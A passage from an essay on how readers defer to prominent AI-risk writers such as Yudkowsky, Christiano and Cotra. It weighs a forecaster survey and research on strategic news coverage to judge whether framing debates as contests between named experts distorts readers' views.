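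This proposal partly supports the defenders, because you can't give a worldview its share without knowing which beliefs belong to it, and names are a convenient way to keep track. But another commenter, who thought Yudkowsky had been the best person in the world to defer to on AI between about 2004 and 2014, said he did not seem to understand other people's positions well. The commenter advised readers to listen to his criticisms of those positions without deferring to him on them. A post about a debate consists largely of such criticisms, so someone who trusts Yudkowsky about the danger has less reason to trust his account of Christiano's position.

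Garfinkel's essay itself had some of the faults of a contest. Ngo thought it amounted to telling people to trust one person less. Someone else feared that readers would put Garfinkel and Christiano in one camp and Yudkowsky in the other. That would be a bad mistake, because Garfinkel put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at a few per cent, while Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky about much of the danger.

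Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly supported his main claim, because he had done little to weigh the failed predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights. He also wished he had explained how he chose the examples, and said he might have dropped one, about whether a theorem on rational choice tells us how AIs will behave. But he still believed that deference to Yudkowsky had a large effect. His evidence was that the "dignity" essay had caused a strong reaction despite containing no substantial new arguments. This is suggestive, but readers could reasonably react to the news that the person who has probably thought longest about a danger has announced that he has given up hope.

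### The same ten people

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of the people who quote a date for advanced AI have worked one out for themselves. If so, many people can seem to agree independently when they are all repeating the same ten or so. If a typical forecaster is wrong by ten years, the average of nine independent forecasters will typically be wrong by a little over three years, but the average of nine people repeating one forecaster will still be wrong by ten.

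That October, Clarke asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on timelines. Ninety-one people answered. The most common answers were Cotra and the respondent's own judgement, each at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone further down. When Clarke and a colleague gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed slightly but the general picture stayed the same.

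So these readers preferred Cotra, who had published a detailed model that forecast a date, to Yudkowsky, whose name comes first in all of Alexander's "contra" titles. This is weak evidence against the idea that readers defer to the most prominent person in the contest. They were still mistaken, since the date in Cotra's 2020 report now looks much too late.

The survey has obvious weaknesses. It didn't ask about takeoff or blogs, and people chose whether to take part. One commenter had expected fewer respondents to claim a view of their own, and suspected some did so because it is cool to have one. Another suggested the survey had measured whom people *claim* to defer to.

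People may not know whom they are deferring to, either. One reader tried to trace the origin of his own timeline and found that it depended largely on Cotra's 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's five or seven years. The numbers had "trickled down" to him, although he would have given their methods less weight if he had come across them for the first time. Cotra later wrote that she deferred heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, who understood the conceptual arguments she cared about and had much more practical experience with the latest AI. Anyone who deferred to her after that was partly deferring to engineers they might not be able to name.

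### "Recurring characters"

When a debate always features the same few people, onlookers may also conclude that nobody else has anything to add. A commenter made this complaint in a discussion of Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for expecting doom, though about Yudkowsky's manner rather than Alexander's posts. The researcher whose private list of disagreements resembled Christiano's had mentioned the list, and Yudkowsky asked why he had kept it private. The commenter replied that Yudkowsky had dismissed other people's ideas for so long that everyone except "recurring characters like Paul Christiano" had learned to keep quiet, even if they thought they had a solution.

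The researcher, a graduate student in mathematics, then gave his reasons in order of importance. Turning his notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of effort. He also had no reputation in the field and feared that people would treat his objections as a newcomer's ramblings. Finally, he expected, correctly, that somebody better known would publish a better reply. The fame of others therefore helped keep him quiet, but by his account it mattered less than the effort.

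Readers didn't lose much from the student's silence, because the two lists overlapped so much. But one of his objections was to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. He took them to believe that AI will become much more capable before alignment failures start to cause trouble. He thought companies might have to solve some alignment problems before they could sell their products, because nobody can deploy a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. A reader who followed only the dispute between the two men could easily have missed this objection.

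### Elections as a game

Political scientists call news coverage "strategic", "game" or "horse race" when it focuses on who is ahead and on tactics. In *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy*, Alon Zoizner combined 54 findings from 32 studies with 38,658 respondents. Strategic coverage raised political cynicism by 0.32 standard deviations and lowered knowledge of the issues by 0.31. It also gave people a slightly worse opinion of the news item (0.22), but Zoizner found no evidence that it made them less likely to take part in politics.

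These effects are modest. In about 59% of random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had not seen strategic coverage would know more about the issues, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

This is probably the critics' best evidence, but it applies only partly to Alexander's posts. A television reporter who spends two minutes on the polls has no time left for tax policy, so viewers learn less about it. Alexander had room for both the joke about Wimbledon and several thousand words on evolution, chain reactions and GDP. Strategic coverage also tends to present politicians as acting out of a desire to win, which gives people a reason to be cynical. Alexander describes Christiano and Yudkowsky as very smart and as trying their hardest to avoid superficial analogies. His posts therefore probably do less harm of either kind, although a reader who skims the headings gets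 something much closer to a report on the polls.

*A mixed report* (2012) describes two experiments on news that combined strategy with substance, which is closer to Alexander's posts. The participants were 451 people aged 18 to 25. All the news made the less knowledgeable participants keener to vote, but strategic news also made them more cynical. Among those who knew more about politics, the combination led to slightly less cynicism. If Alexander's readers are similar, his posts risk making the newcomers he was trying to help more cynical, but not the rationalists who already knew the arguments.

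Other studies have found different results. In *Media in the game of politics* (2008), which also used two experiments, strategic news had a stronger effect on people who knew more. For *Substance Matters*, de Vreese and van Praag surveyed a panel of 703 people before the 2006 Dutch elections and analysed newspaper and television coverage of the campaign. Contrary to their expectations, strategic news had no effect on cynicism. During a real campaign people hear about politics from many sources, so one kind of coverage may have little effect on its own. The same could be true of someone who reads Alexander along with a dozen other writers on AI.

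### Names next to claims

Readers also learn from a title with two surnames that experts disagree. *Public controversy and citizens' attitude formation about animal research* reports three experiments on whether a critical statement by an expert in a news article changes readers' attitudes. Readers tended to shift slightly toward the expert's view, but most of the effects were not statistically significant. The statement accounted for about 7% of the variation in overall acceptance of animal research in one experiment, 2% in another and 1% in the last. Alexander's readers may be easier to influence, because far fewer people have feelings about takeoff speeds than about animal experiments. Still, the small effects are a reason not to assume that people adopt the opinion of whichever expert they have just read.

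How readers explain the disagreement also matters. They may decide that one expert is biased or incompetent, or that nobody knows enough yet to settle the question. The commenters who judged Yudkowsky by his temper or his reluctance to bet were looking for an explanation in his character. Putting his name in the title probably encourages this, but these commenters had read an unedited transcript, where his temper would have been obvious under any title.

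Defenders of naming the people in a dispute reasonably argue that names help readers remember that the views belong to different people. For example, somebody reads that no slightly worse atomic bomb came before the first one, and then that slightly worse versions nearly always come first. The text seems to contradict itself unless the reader remembers that two different people hold these views.

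But a label may not improve people's judgement. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined experiments in which people rated the accuracy of news, and compared those that displayed each item's source (112 effects) with those that didn't (147). People who could see the source were no better at telling true news from false, and if anything did slightly worse (estimated difference −0.22, 95% confidence interval −0.47 to 0.03). The two sets of studies may have differed in other ways, and knowing which outlet published a headline is not much like knowing that an argument is Christiano's. The defenders also need people to be able to keep two arguments apart, which the analysis didn't test.

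The same analysis included 31 samples in which researchers varied whether the news suited the participants' politics. Whether it did had no significant effect on how well people told true news from false, but it affected how sceptical they were. If loyalty to Yudkowsky or Christiano works like loyalty to a party, it may change how suspicious readers are of an argument without making them worse at spotting a bad one.

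None of these experiments used a blog about AI alignment, but one that did would not be difficult to run. One group would read the April 2022 post as Alexander published it. A second would read a version that kept the names but dropped "contra", the torch and the announcement of a winner, and a third would read a version that also replaced the names with "the gradual view" and "the sudden view". Everyone would then answer the same questions, such as how likely the gradualist thought a fast takeoff was and what the two sides agree on. Comparing the first two groups would test the critics' complaint, and comparing the last two would test the defenders' reply. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on political knowledge, the researchers would need about 165 readers for each version, nearly five times as many as answered Harth's survey.
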